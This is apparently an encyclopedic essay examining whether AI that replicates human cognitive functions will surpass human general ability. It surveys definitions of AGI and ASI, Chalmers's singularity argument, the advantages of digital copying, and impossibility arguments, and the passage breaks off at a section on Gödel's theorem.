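# Whether AI that replicates human cognitive functions will exceed human general ability

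## What it would mean to exceed human general ability

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do work for which people use their minds, such as calculating, translating, diagnosing and planning. Since the field began in the 1950s, some researchers have expected machines to become better than people at thinking in general. One old argument for this draws on the history of machines. Early machines added to what people could do. Later ones reproduced some of the mental functions behind human abilities, and eventually surpassed the best people at several of them. If the same happened across all the functions that make up human thought, machines would exceed people in general ability. General ability means competence across the wide range of cognitive tasks that people perform, including new ones, rather than skill at a single task, however great.

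Debates about this prospect often conflate whether machines can exceed human general ability, whether they will, and when. Whether they can depends on physics, computation and the nature of thought. Whether they will also depends on money, energy, data and the decisions of the people who build them. When they will depends on rates of progress. If someone thinks there is a 90% chance that machines can exceed people, a 70% chance that they will if they can, and a 50% chance that it will happen before 2040 if it happens at all, those estimates imply about a 32% chance of it happening before 2040 (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5). Someone else could reach the same 32% while feeling certain that it will happen eventually but expecting slow progress. A new argument about the nature of thought might change only one of their estimates.

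### Extending a mind and reproducing its functions

A machine extends a person's abilities when it adds to what they can do and they still do the rest of the thinking. For example, when an engineer uses a pocket calculator to check a bridge design, the calculator does the multiplying, but the engineer still chooses the formula, enters the loads and notices when an answer is absurd.

A chess engine can choose its moves and win without human help. This is functional replication, in which a machine performs the same cognitive function as a person, by whatever internal process. Stockfish, for example, examines millions of positions a second, which no grandmaster does. A program that reproduced the activity of a human brain cell by cell, which is still hypothetical, would be a case of mechanistic replication, because it would perform the functions of thought by a process resembling the one in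 a person's head.

Whether a machine extends or replicates a human ability depends on how large a task one has in mind. A calculator does all of long division, and does it better than anyone, so it counts as an extension only within a larger job such as checking a bridge. Exceeding people at one function is therefore nothing new. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) presents a Google DeepMind scheme for grading systems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). It classes calculator software as "No AI". Among systems with a narrow task, it places the chess computer Deep Blue at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults, and the chess program Stockfish above all humans.

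The same scheme grades systems by what they can do, not how they do it, so a machine could exceed people without thinking as they do. The internal process still matters for interpreting the evidence. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), an analysis of what AI tests miss, argues that because AI systems lack some of the processes behind human performance, people's intuitions about how AI behaviour carries over from task to task are badly wrong. A person who can draft a sound contract can almost certainly count its pages, but a machine that can draft one needs to be tested separately on counting them.

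### Which people, and with which tools

Whether a system exceeds human ability depends on the human baseline, meaning the people we compare it with. The marks in the table below are invented, and show how a panel might score work on five tasks, each out of 100.

| Task | AI system | Median adult | Leading expert in that task | Large organised group of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a contract | 90 | 10 | 85 | 95 |
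| Diagnosing an illness from case notes | 85 | 15 | 85 | 93 |
| Proving a new theorem | 80 | 2 | 75 | 90 |
| Mastering an unfamiliar game | 55 | 50 | 80 | 85 |
| Designing a passenger aircraft | 15 | 1 | 20 | 90 |

The system beats the median adult at all five tasks. It matches or beats the leading expert at three of them and loses to the organised group at all five. Its profile is jagged, meaning that it is far above people on some tasks and below them on others. The expert column combines different people, since the best translator is unlikely to be the best diagnostician as well. A system can have a broader range of abilities than anyone who has ever lived and still be worse than a specialist at every task.

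An average does not settle the matter either, because it depends on which tasks are included. The experts lead the system by 69 to 65 over all five tasks, but without the game the system leads by 67.5 to 66.25.

Researchers have chosen different human baselines. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would report a system's percentile within that sample separately for ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard. Morris and colleagues count only adults who have the skill being tested, so a test of English writing compares the system with people who are literate and fluent in English. The median of that group is much harder to reach than the median of the whole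 population.

*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose research experiments, uses a far more demanding comparison. It paid 24 people with research experience in the relevant areas to spend 4 to 16 hours each reading up on the field. At least two experts then attempted each task, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and the best attempt became the baseline. This kind of baseline rises with the number of people who try, so beating the best of two or three specialists is a weaker result than beating the best in the world.

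Some reject the whole comparison because of this variety. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point because people differ in ability, education and access to tools, there is no agreed way to combine their abilities, and people may not be general problem-solvers in any formal sense. The objection is sound against an unqualified claim that a machine is "at human level". It is much weaker against a claim about specified people, tasks and tools, and weaker still if a machine outperforms every group that anyone proposes.

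Tools complicate the comparison between AI and people because they raise the human baseline. An accountant with a spreadsheet is harder to outperform than one with a pencil. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people the same tools as the AI system. Morris and colleagues think the right choice of tools may vary with the task. To decide whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the driver it would replace.

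### AGI and ASI

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines two important points on this scale. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system at roughly median human level on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. A single ASI may consist of millions of copies working in parallel, so the comparison can be between two groups.

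The report illustrates the higher bar, ASI, by comparing it with tens of thousands of coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and cultural resources of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better than these experts on virtually any problem, and would finish sooner, perhaps in a tenth of the time. With 20,000 experts, that means outperforming 200,000 person-years of work in about a year.

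Limiting the experts to 2010 technology keeps the baseline from moving. If they could use any technology they invented, they could in principle build an ASI and let it solve the problem, and no machine would ever count as superhuman. But with this limit, a machine could beat the 2010 group and still lose to a group equipped with the AI of its own day. Genewein and colleagues consider an alternative that would avoid this problem, in which a system counts as an ASI once adding a large group of people to it no longer improves its results. They set it aside because it might be a much higher bar and because people could wrongly conclude that humans would have no further role.

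The gap between the two definitions is large. A machine at expert level in every field would be well past AGI but might still do worse than an organised research effort. Morris and colleagues set a lower threshold for ASI, which is outperforming every individual human across a wide range of tasks. If the system in the table outperformed the world's best specialist in every row, and the table covered most cognitive work, the system would be an ASI by their standard but might not meet the one in *From AGI to ASI*. "AI will exceed human general ability" can therefore be true in one of these senses years before it is true in another, if it ever is.

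### A score that does not mention people

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without any reference to humans. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they begin with an informal definition, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then make each part exact. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment is in effect a task: it answers each action with a new observation and a reward, a number that tells the agent how well it is doing. Chess with a reward for winning is an environment, and so is guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The Legg-Hutter score of an agent π is

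Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could describe. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale that stops at 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Every extra bit halves the weight, so a task with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and a task with a 20-bit description about one millionth. In words, the score is an agent's average reward over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more.

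Some weighting is unavoidable, because nobody can average over infinitely many tasks and give each the same weight. Legg and Hutter justify their weighting by Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the data. An intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Agents that generalise in the simple way tend to score higher on Legg and Hutter's measure.

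Deep Blue does very badly on Legg and Hutter's measure. It earns a high reward at chess, but chess is one fairly complex task with a small weight, and Deep Blue earns little reward anywhere else. Legg and Hutter conclude that it would score below a crude learning program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

Nobody can compute the score exactly, because it depends on K(μ), the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. One can keep finding shorter programs without ever being sure of having found the shortest, since some of the remaining candidates may run forever and no general method can tell which of them will eventually stop. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to turn the definition into a practical test, so they approximate the score instead.

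The definition has critics on other grounds. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Genewein and colleagues, who use the score only as an informal guide, concede that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure of usefulness in this one. They value the score because it makes intelligence a continuum on which human level has no special status. However, the formula does not show that engineers can move along this scale with a practical amount of resources, and the brute-force algorithms known to climb it need very rapidly growing computing power for each further step.

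### How current systems work and where they stand

The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, which are large webs of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Biological neurons loosely inspired the units, but developers design the systems to replicate cognitive functions rather than copy the brain in detail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build these systems in stages.

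In pretraining, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, mostly text written by people. For text, the network usually predicts what comes next, and after each error an algorithm adjusts the connections to make the next prediction slightly better. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model broad knowledge of what people have written.

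Next, in reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. Sometimes the reward reflects the preferences of human judges. For verifiable tasks, whose answers can be checked reliably and easily, it can come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Such a check can reward a solution that appears nowhere in the human examples.

The last ingredient is extra computation when the model is used. Before answering, the model writes out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", in which it can divide a problem into parts and compare possible solutions. Through 2025, improvements came increasingly from this extra computation and from training after pretraining, and less from larger models alone. Developers also connect models to web browsers, memory and other software so that they can carry out long tasks as "agents".

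As of December 2026, these methods have produced systems that perform extremely well at some tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a model that solved two open problems in black hole physics and took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a computer-checkable form. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still listed independent multi-day projects and mathematics requiring novel insight among the things AI could not do. AI has since produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch and helped translate a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Genewein and colleagues nevertheless find clear weaknesses in learning continually after training, handling very long contexts and planning robustly. They judge current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general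 enough to count as AGI.

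## The argument that replication leads to surpassing

### From tools to thinking machines

In 1877 the German philosopher Ernst Kapp argued that people unconsciously model their tools on their own organs. A bent finger becomes a hook, a hollow hand becomes a bowl, and nerves become telegraph cables. In the 1960s the media theorist Marshall McLuhan kept only the likeness in function. On this view, the wheel does the work of feet and clothing the work of skin, with more power or speed. McLuhan thought that machines had extended the body, that electric media were extending the nervous system, and that the last step would be to simulate consciousness, by which he seems to have meant creative and higher thought.

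Brey (2000), in *Theories of Technology as Extension of Human Faculties*, finds exceptions to both theories. Aeroplanes and fishing nets do not look like any organ, and electric lamps give light, which no human faculty does. Brey proposes instead that people start with body and mind as means of carrying out their intentions, and that every artefact adds to those means. This version has no obvious exceptions, but it also implies much less. A lamp adds to people's means just as a computer does, and Brey's thesis does not suggest that machines will take over human faculties one by one until none is left. The history of tools is therefore not enough by itself to support an argument about thinking machines.

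In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) proposes a way for a machine to outdo its designer. He begins with machines that amplify muscle. A workman whose body supplies about a tenth of one horsepower may control a thousand. An intelligence amplifier with the same ratio would let a person apply an IQ of a million to a problem.

Ashby describes solving a problem as selecting the right answer from all the possible ones. Producing possible answers is easy. A child who doodles symbols at random for long enough will write cos²x + sin²x = 1, along with many false formulas, and learning mathematics is largely learning to stop writing the false ones. A machine could therefore take possible answers from a random source and reject them until one passes a test.

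Ashby argued that a small selection can set off a much larger one, in reply to the objection that a machine can select only what its designer built it to select. Suppose someone chooses between two plumbers, Brown and Green, and picks Green. That is one bit of selection. A secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is 15.6 bits, because 2^15.6 is about 50,000. In the same way, a designer who can specify a test for good answers does not need to be able to find one.

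The search may take far too long, however. If a solution has 1,000 parts and each part has 100 possible values, there are 100^1,000 combinations, and no machine could try them all. If the machine can settle each part separately, it needs only 100,000 trials, which take a little over a day at one per second. Ashby thought the structure of real problems would often bring the number of trials closer to 100,000, but he left open how often. The method also depends on a test that only good answers pass. Such a test is much easier to provide for chess or formal proof than for Ashby's own example, a society with low unemployment, little violent crime and a decent minimum income, because a machine would need a good model of society to try out thousands of policies.

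In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wrote that some large information and control systems had already moved from "mechanical extension" of human operators to replacing them, and that the remaining operators mainly did what engineers had failed to automate. He wanted a partnership instead, in which people would set goals and judge results while computers did the routine work. In 1957 he had recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs.

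Licklider expected the partnership between people and computers to be temporary. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much militarily significant thinking before 1980, which left about 15 years for the partnership, though Licklider added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. He conceded that machines would eventually dominate thinking partly to avoid a quarrel with AI enthusiasts. He had little evidence for this beyond a few programs with narrow abilities, including one that proved geometry theorems about as fast as Brooklyn high school students.

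In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good considered a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* quotes a passage in which Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

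That forecast failed, though Good's guess about the design was more accurate. Good (1962) had suggested that programming techniques alone might not be enough and that machines might need a structure resembling the brain's. Good (1965) predicted "vast artificial neural circuitry", and the leading systems of 2026 are neural networks. But the intelligence explosion argument starts from a machine that already surpasses everyone at everything, including machine design, and gives no reason to expect such a machine.

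### The argument in five premises

A general version of the argument, applied to one cognitive function at a time, runs as follows:

1. Machines extend a human cognitive function.
2. That function rests on a physical mechanism.
3. People can build that mechanism, or another that does the same work.
4. Nothing fixes the human level as a ceiling.
5. Builders will go on improving the machine.

Therefore, machines will surpass people at that function.

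The first premise has the most historical support, from the abacus to the search engine, but the conclusion does not depend on it. If the other four premises are true, machines will surpass people even at functions that no tool has ever assisted. This history matters mainly as evidence for the third premise, because engineers have repeatedly built machines that do parts of mental work.

Medical evidence supports the second premise. A stroke in one region of the brain can take away a person's speech and leave other abilities largely intact, which is hard to explain unless speech depends on that region. The second premise gives some support to the third, because if a physical mechanism performs a function, then at least one arrangement of matter can perform it. This does not show that engineers can find a suitable arrangement or afford to build it.

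The human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and a data centre has neither constraint. Some functions do have a ceiling that people already reach, however. An attentive adult never loses at noughts and crosses, so no machine can play it better. Nor can a machine beat a person at predicting fair coin tosses. Few of the tasks people care about are like this, but these cases show that the fourth premise needs checking for each function. Diminishing returns, where each further gain takes more resources than the last, are more likely than a hard limit.

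The fifth premise is one of the weakest because it is a prediction about what people will pay for and permit. The third is also weak for functions that no machine yet performs well. The argument supports a conclusion about general ability only if it holds for nearly all functions and for their combination. If general ability depended on ten functions, each with an independent 90% chance of being replicated by some date, the chance of replicating all ten would be about 35%. The chances are probably not independent, because one method, such as training a large neural network, can produce many abilities at once. The argument therefore depends heavily on how many functions a single method can replicate.

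### Chalmers's version

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, puts the argument in a form that makes it easier to see what a critic has to deny. The philosopher David Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

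1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers calls the premises equivalence, extension and amplification. His "extension" means improving on a human-level AI, not extending a person's abilities the way a calculator extends an engineer's.

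Chalmers offers two arguments for the equivalence premise. The emulation argument starts from the claim that the brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that obey physical laws. It then claims that people will eventually be able to emulate this machine by simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate behaviour. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, so anything that behaves like an intelligent person counts as AI, whether or not it is conscious. Critics have rejected each step, and some hold that no computer could do what the brain does.

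The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. A critic can answer that evolution needed a very complex history or extraordinary luck. In 2010, Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

### Why matching people is not enough

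Even if the equivalence premise is true, it does not follow that machines will surpass people, because that depends on how their builders reached human level. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction, the standard way of making a human-level intelligence today, is very reliable but not obviously extendible. If parents became better at conceiving, they would have more children, but the children would not be more intelligent. Genetic engineering might change this, but only by adding a new method to the old one.

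Brain emulation has the same limitation. The first emulations might be crude, and better ones would come closer to the original person, but even an exact emulation would be only as intelligent as that person. Chalmers nevertheless expects emulation to help indirectly. Researchers could run an emulation faster, modify it, or experiment on it to learn how thinking works, and so find a method that can be improved to produce more intelligent systems.

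Chalmers thinks direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are all likely to be extendible. Programmers can nearly always improve a program, and they can give a learning system a better algorithm or more training. This is plausible for the first few steps, and the second premise requires no more than that, because a human-level system needs to improve only enough to pass the most intelligent person. That may still be a long way, since Chalmers's "AI" starts at the level of the average adult.

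The amplification premise requires much more. Chalmers bases it on a "proportionality thesis", the claim that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the 49th will be over 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, no generation will be more than about 21% above the starting point. Both calculations assume that intelligence can be measured on a scale where such percentages are meaningful, and Chalmers concedes that the argument can succeed on one scale and fail on another.

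Chalmers also restates the argument for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single quantity. Suppose machines better than people at programming could build machines better still, so that programming ability kept rising. Other abilities would rise with it only if they were correlated with programming, or with the ability to build systems that had them. He suspects that enough abilities would be, but calls the extent of correlation an open question. This matters greatly for general ability, because if programming ability soared while social judgement stayed the same, the machines' abilities would be extremely uneven.

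Even if all of this works, defeaters could still prevent the outcome. Some are situational, such as a war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational, since people may not want to build more intelligent systems, governments may forbid it, or the systems themselves may decline to create successors. Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely. His conclusion is therefore conditional on the absence of defeaters, and someone who expects a lasting worldwide ban on advanced AI could accept every premise.

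### The 2012 reply

A journal symposium produced 26 commentaries on the paper. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) counts about seven of the commentators as wholehearted sceptics, only three of whom engaged with the arguments for the premises in detail.

The exchange changed Chalmers's mind about evolution. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that intelligent life might be extraordinarily rare. Wherever it arose, its members would look back on a history in which evolution had succeeded, so its success here is weak evidence that the task is easy. The separate evolution of intelligence in other animals, such as octopuses, is better evidence, because humans would exist to observe the result whether or not it had happened. Chalmers kept the evolutionary argument only as support and made emulation the main argument for the equivalence premise. He does not dwell on a drawback of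 this change, which is that emulation is not clearly an extendible method, so his case now depends more on the step from emulation to some other method.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers answered that the step from AI to AI+ needs only a small, finite extension, and that more intelligent systems would then find new methods. This reply successfully defends the second premise but leaves the third uncertain, because nobody knows whether new methods would keep appearing fast enough. Chalmers thought the whole case might depend on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on it.

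Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, argued that designing something more intelligent than a human would require complete self-knowledge. Chalmers replied that brute-force emulation could work with little theoretical understanding, and that machine learning and artificial evolution might take a quite different route from human intelligence. Other commentators thought AI would lack understanding, a body or a culture. Chalmers proposed building these in, for example by giving the system a robotic body and other intelligent systems to live among.

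A teacher in an audience at Berkeley parodied the argument by defining a superteacher as someone we teach to surpass all existing teachers. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone expects this to happen. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the capacity of the human brain eventually limits what any teacher can achieve. The first problem applies equally to machines, but the second is less serious for them because engineers can enlarge a computer.

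### What digital systems gain from speed and copying

Differences in hardware are another reason to doubt that machines would stop at human level. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compares how brains and digital models store knowledge. What a person knows depends on the particular brain that learned it and dies with that brain, which Hinton calls "mortal" computation. A digital model is a set of numbers, the strengths of its connections, and any suitable computer can run it. If one machine breaks, another can continue from a saved copy.

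People pass on knowledge by talking, writing and demonstrating, which Hinton calls slow and painful. Identical digital models can instead each study different data and then average the changes to their connections. If 1,000 copies each read a different 1,000 books, every copy can end up with something learned from all one million books. Hinton thinks this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. This approach requires a lot of energy and precisely made hardware.

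Genewein and colleagues add several other advantages that grow with computing power. Current models can take in several books within seconds and memorise large parts of the internet, and developers can enlarge a system's working memory or move it to a better computer. Developers can also start copies when there is work and pause them when there is none. For these reasons, Genewein and colleagues think that AI systems, at least in groups, are unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence.

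They also discuss a possible drawback, which they credit to Neil Lawrence. People can communicate only a small fraction of what goes on in their heads, and this may force them to form compact ideas about the world and one another. A machine that can exchange vast amounts of raw data is under less pressure to form such ideas. Models trained on human writing seem to reason with human abstractions, but that may not be enough to overcome the problem.

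Suppose a system exactly as capable as a competent human researcher ran 50 times faster, in 1,000 copies. If a person works 2,000 hours a year and the copies never stop, they would do 219,000 person-years of work in a year. Through speed and copying, they would slightly exceed the 200,000 person-years of the 20,000 experts in the earlier illustration of ASI, even though each copy is still at human level.

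The benefit depends on the task:

- **Work that divides easily.** Reviewing 100,000 documents at two hours each would take a person 100 years. The copies finish in four hours.
- **One long chain of reasoning.** If every step depends on the one before, only one copy can work at a time. Ten years of a person's work takes that copy about 17 days, and the other 999 do not help.
- **Work that waits for the physical world.** If a project needs a year of analysis and then a year of observing patients, the copies shorten it from two years to slightly more than one.
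- **Problems that need a lucky idea.** If each copy has an independent 1% chance of finding the idea, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99.99%. If all the copies share the same blind spot, it may be no better than 1%.

The last case is the most important for general ability. Copies of one system are likely to share its blind spots, while a large group of human experts has more varied training. Someone also has to recognise the right idea among 1,000 proposals, which is easy for a formal proof and hard for a business strategy. Copies that work as many hours as the experts may therefore not match their results.

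Whether this imaginary system surpasses people depends on how surpassing is defined. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so running faster does not turn AI into AI+. But in his reply to McDermott, he argues that speed and numbers alone could come close to AI++, and imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Genewein and colleagues likewise say that running more copies would not make an individual model more intelligent, but might produce organisations far more capable than their members. If surpassing is defined by results, speed and numbers count for the kinds of work they improve.

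### Copying the brain or finding another way

A popular version of the argument leaves out most of these distinctions. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave it in a speech at the University of Toronto on 6 June 2025. He predicted that AI will one day do everything people can do, because "the brain is a biological computer" and so a digital computer should be able to do the same things (university recording; extracts transcribed in Shimabukuro, 2025). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*, he thought this might take three, five or perhaps ten years, and called current AI "so deficient".

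Sutskever's sentence covers the second and third of the five premises. It supports the claim that machines can match people, but the claim that they will surpass people depends on the further premises about ceilings and improvement. The sentence also gives no reason to predict a particular date.

More importantly, the comparison does not specify whether the digital computer would copy the brain or do its work in another way, as aircraft fly without flapping their wings. If engineers copied the brain closely enough, they could reasonably expect the copy to have the full range of human abilities, because the brain has them. But, as Chalmers points out, better copying would not take them beyond the human level, except in speed and the number of copies.

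Engineers can keep improving a system that works differently from the brain without first understanding the brain, but they have less assurance than with a replica that it will have all the brain's abilities. The Wright brothers knew from birds that something heavier than air could fly, but they had to build an airplane to find out whether a fixed wing and a propeller would work. Airliners now carry hundreds of people faster than any bird can fly, but they cannot land on a branch or get their energy from eating insects. A machine that surpasses people by other means may have similar gaps. These would matter little for some jobs, but they would be direct evidence against a claim that the machine exceeds human general ability.

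Therefore, even if the brain proves that a machine can have general ability and machine learning proves that engineers can keep improving a machine, it doesn't follow that one system will have both properties. Chalmers answers that emulation would help researchers find an extendible method. No one has emulated a human brain, so for now the evidence that neural networks can cover the whole range of human thought has to come from what those networks can do.

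## Arguments that machines cannot match human general ability

Some researchers think such evidence will never appear, however much machines improve. They draw on the mathematics of complex systems, a theorem in logic, the theory of computational difficulty and the role of the body in thought. Some of their arguments, if sound, would rule out only mechanistic replication. To show that machines cannot match human general ability, they would also have to rule out other ways of doing the brain's work.

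### Complex systems and changing conditions

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend the claim of their earlier book that AGI is mathematically impossible. Their argument has four steps:

1. A computer can only run algorithms, and every algorithm implements a mathematical model.
2. Human intelligence is the behaviour of a complex system, namely the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
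3. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
4. Therefore, no program can reproduce the behaviour that such a system generates.

A complex system in this sense never settles into equilibrium, its parts affect one another, and the set of states it can be in keeps changing. Conversation is one of the main examples, because speakers change the context and their own intentions as they talk.

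To support the third step, Landgrebe and Smith use the concept of ergodicity. A process X is ergodic if the average along one long history equals the average over all possible histories:

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt → E[X] as T grows

Rolling a fair die is ergodic. One die rolled a million times and a million dice rolled once both average about 3.5.

They borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the average wealth of a very large group grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about half the time, and a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100 and plays 100 rounds, the expected wealth is about $13,150, but the median player has 52 cents. About 86% of players lose money, while a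 few end up with enough to pull up the average.

Landgrebe and Smith see a similar danger in machine learning. Training reduces a model's average error on past examples, but a low error guarantees good results on new cases only if they come from the same probability distribution. They think human life never meets this condition because complex systems keep producing situations unlike earlier ones.

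Models often fail when conditions change, but non-ergodicity alone is not enough to make them fail. Suppose half the coins in a bag have two heads and the other half have two tails, and someone draws one coin and tosses it forever. Across all the coins, half the tosses are heads, but the drawn coin gives either all heads or all tails. The process is non-ergodic, yet one toss is enough to predict the rest. Peters's gamble is also easy to learn, since a few rounds reveal both multipliers. Landgrebe and Smith themselves warn that the gamble does not generalise to real complex systems. Their case therefore depends on a separate claim, that human life contains kinds of novelty that no machine could handle.

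### Two theoretical defences of AI

Defenders of neural networks often cite the universal approximation theorem. According to it, a network with a single layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs to any desired accuracy, if it has enough units. If intelligent behaviour is a function from situations to responses, some network can represent it.

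Landgrebe and Smith correctly reply that the existence of such a network does not mean that training will find it. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) cites a 1992 proof by Blum and Rivest that deciding whether a network of just three units can fit a given set of examples is NP-complete. This means that no known method solves every case quickly. The proof concerns the worst case, however, and developers routinely train networks with billions of connections.

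Landgrebe and Smith also object that the theorem covers only fixed functions with bounded inputs, whereas human behaviour is open-ended and changes over time. This objection is less convincing because one can count a person's past experience, which is finite over a lifetime, as part of the input. Someone who answers the same question differently on Monday and Tuesday has had another day's experience by Tuesday, so the input is different.

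The other defence is the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, named after the physicist David Deutsch among others. It holds that a universal computer, which Deutsch took to be a quantum computer, can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. A brain is a finite physical system, so a computer could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith do not think the mind is anything non-physical, but they have three answers:

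- The principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem.
- A simulation would need the equations and starting state of about 10^26 interacting particles, plus the surroundings with which they exchange energy and information. Nobody can obtain these.
- Even an exact simulation would reproduce only one brain's history and would not predict an open environment.

The practical difficulty is a good reason to doubt that anyone will copy a brain particle by particle. But Chalmers's emulation argument requires only approximately the same behaviour, which may take far less detail, though nobody knows how much is enough. The answer about prediction does not help Landgrebe and Smith, because people cannot predict an open environment either. A simulation that coped with it as well as the original person would match human ability.

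### From an incomplete model to an unmatched ability

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), the computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport replies to the book in which Landgrebe and Smith first made their case. He argues that a complete model of the brain would be necessary only for emulation, his term for replicating the brain's mechanisms.

*Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov although its programmers had no model of his brain.

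Landgrebe and Smith could answer that chess has fixed rules, whereas conversation and adapting to new situations need the whole organism. They note that even partial disturbances of the brain, such as intoxication, impair its functioning. But damage to a system shows only which parts that system needs, and other systems with the same abilities may not need them. For example, a petrol car will not run with a broken fuel pump, but electric cars run without one.

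Rapaport thinks an imperfect model may be enough in open-ended settings, because people get by with imperfect models too. In their book, Landgrebe and Smith say self-driving cars must have the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Human drivers are not that reliable, and Rapaport would compare the total number of serious accidents that human drivers and self-driving cars have. Landgrebe and Smith also warn that a machine might give a routine reply to an urgent cry for help, but a person under pressure might do the same.

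Rapaport also objects that the book does not prove that fully modeling complex systems is impossible. Landgrebe and Smith offer nothing comparable to the logicians' proof that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. At most, they show that nobody can fully model complex systems with today's mathematics.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument, if it worked, would also count against human learning, because people too learn from a limited past and have no guarantee that the future will resemble it. Yet they write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, which is what they mean by intelligence. So they accept that a physical system can do this, and evolution produced the brain without a mathematical model of it. To exclude machines, they need the further premise that nothing a computer can run would do the same. They assert this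 premise, but it does not follow from ergodicity theory.

Some who argue that machines cannot match human general ability make the testable prediction that machines will fail on sequences absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false, since AI systems have solved open mathematical problems whose solutions nobody had written down. A more charitable reading is that machines will fail when the rules keep changing, as in running a business or raising a child, and mathematical results provide little evidence about that.

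### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements about whole numbers unproved. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that human minds therefore cannot be machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) presents a version about statements that a mechanical check could refute by finding a counterexample, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes". In outline:

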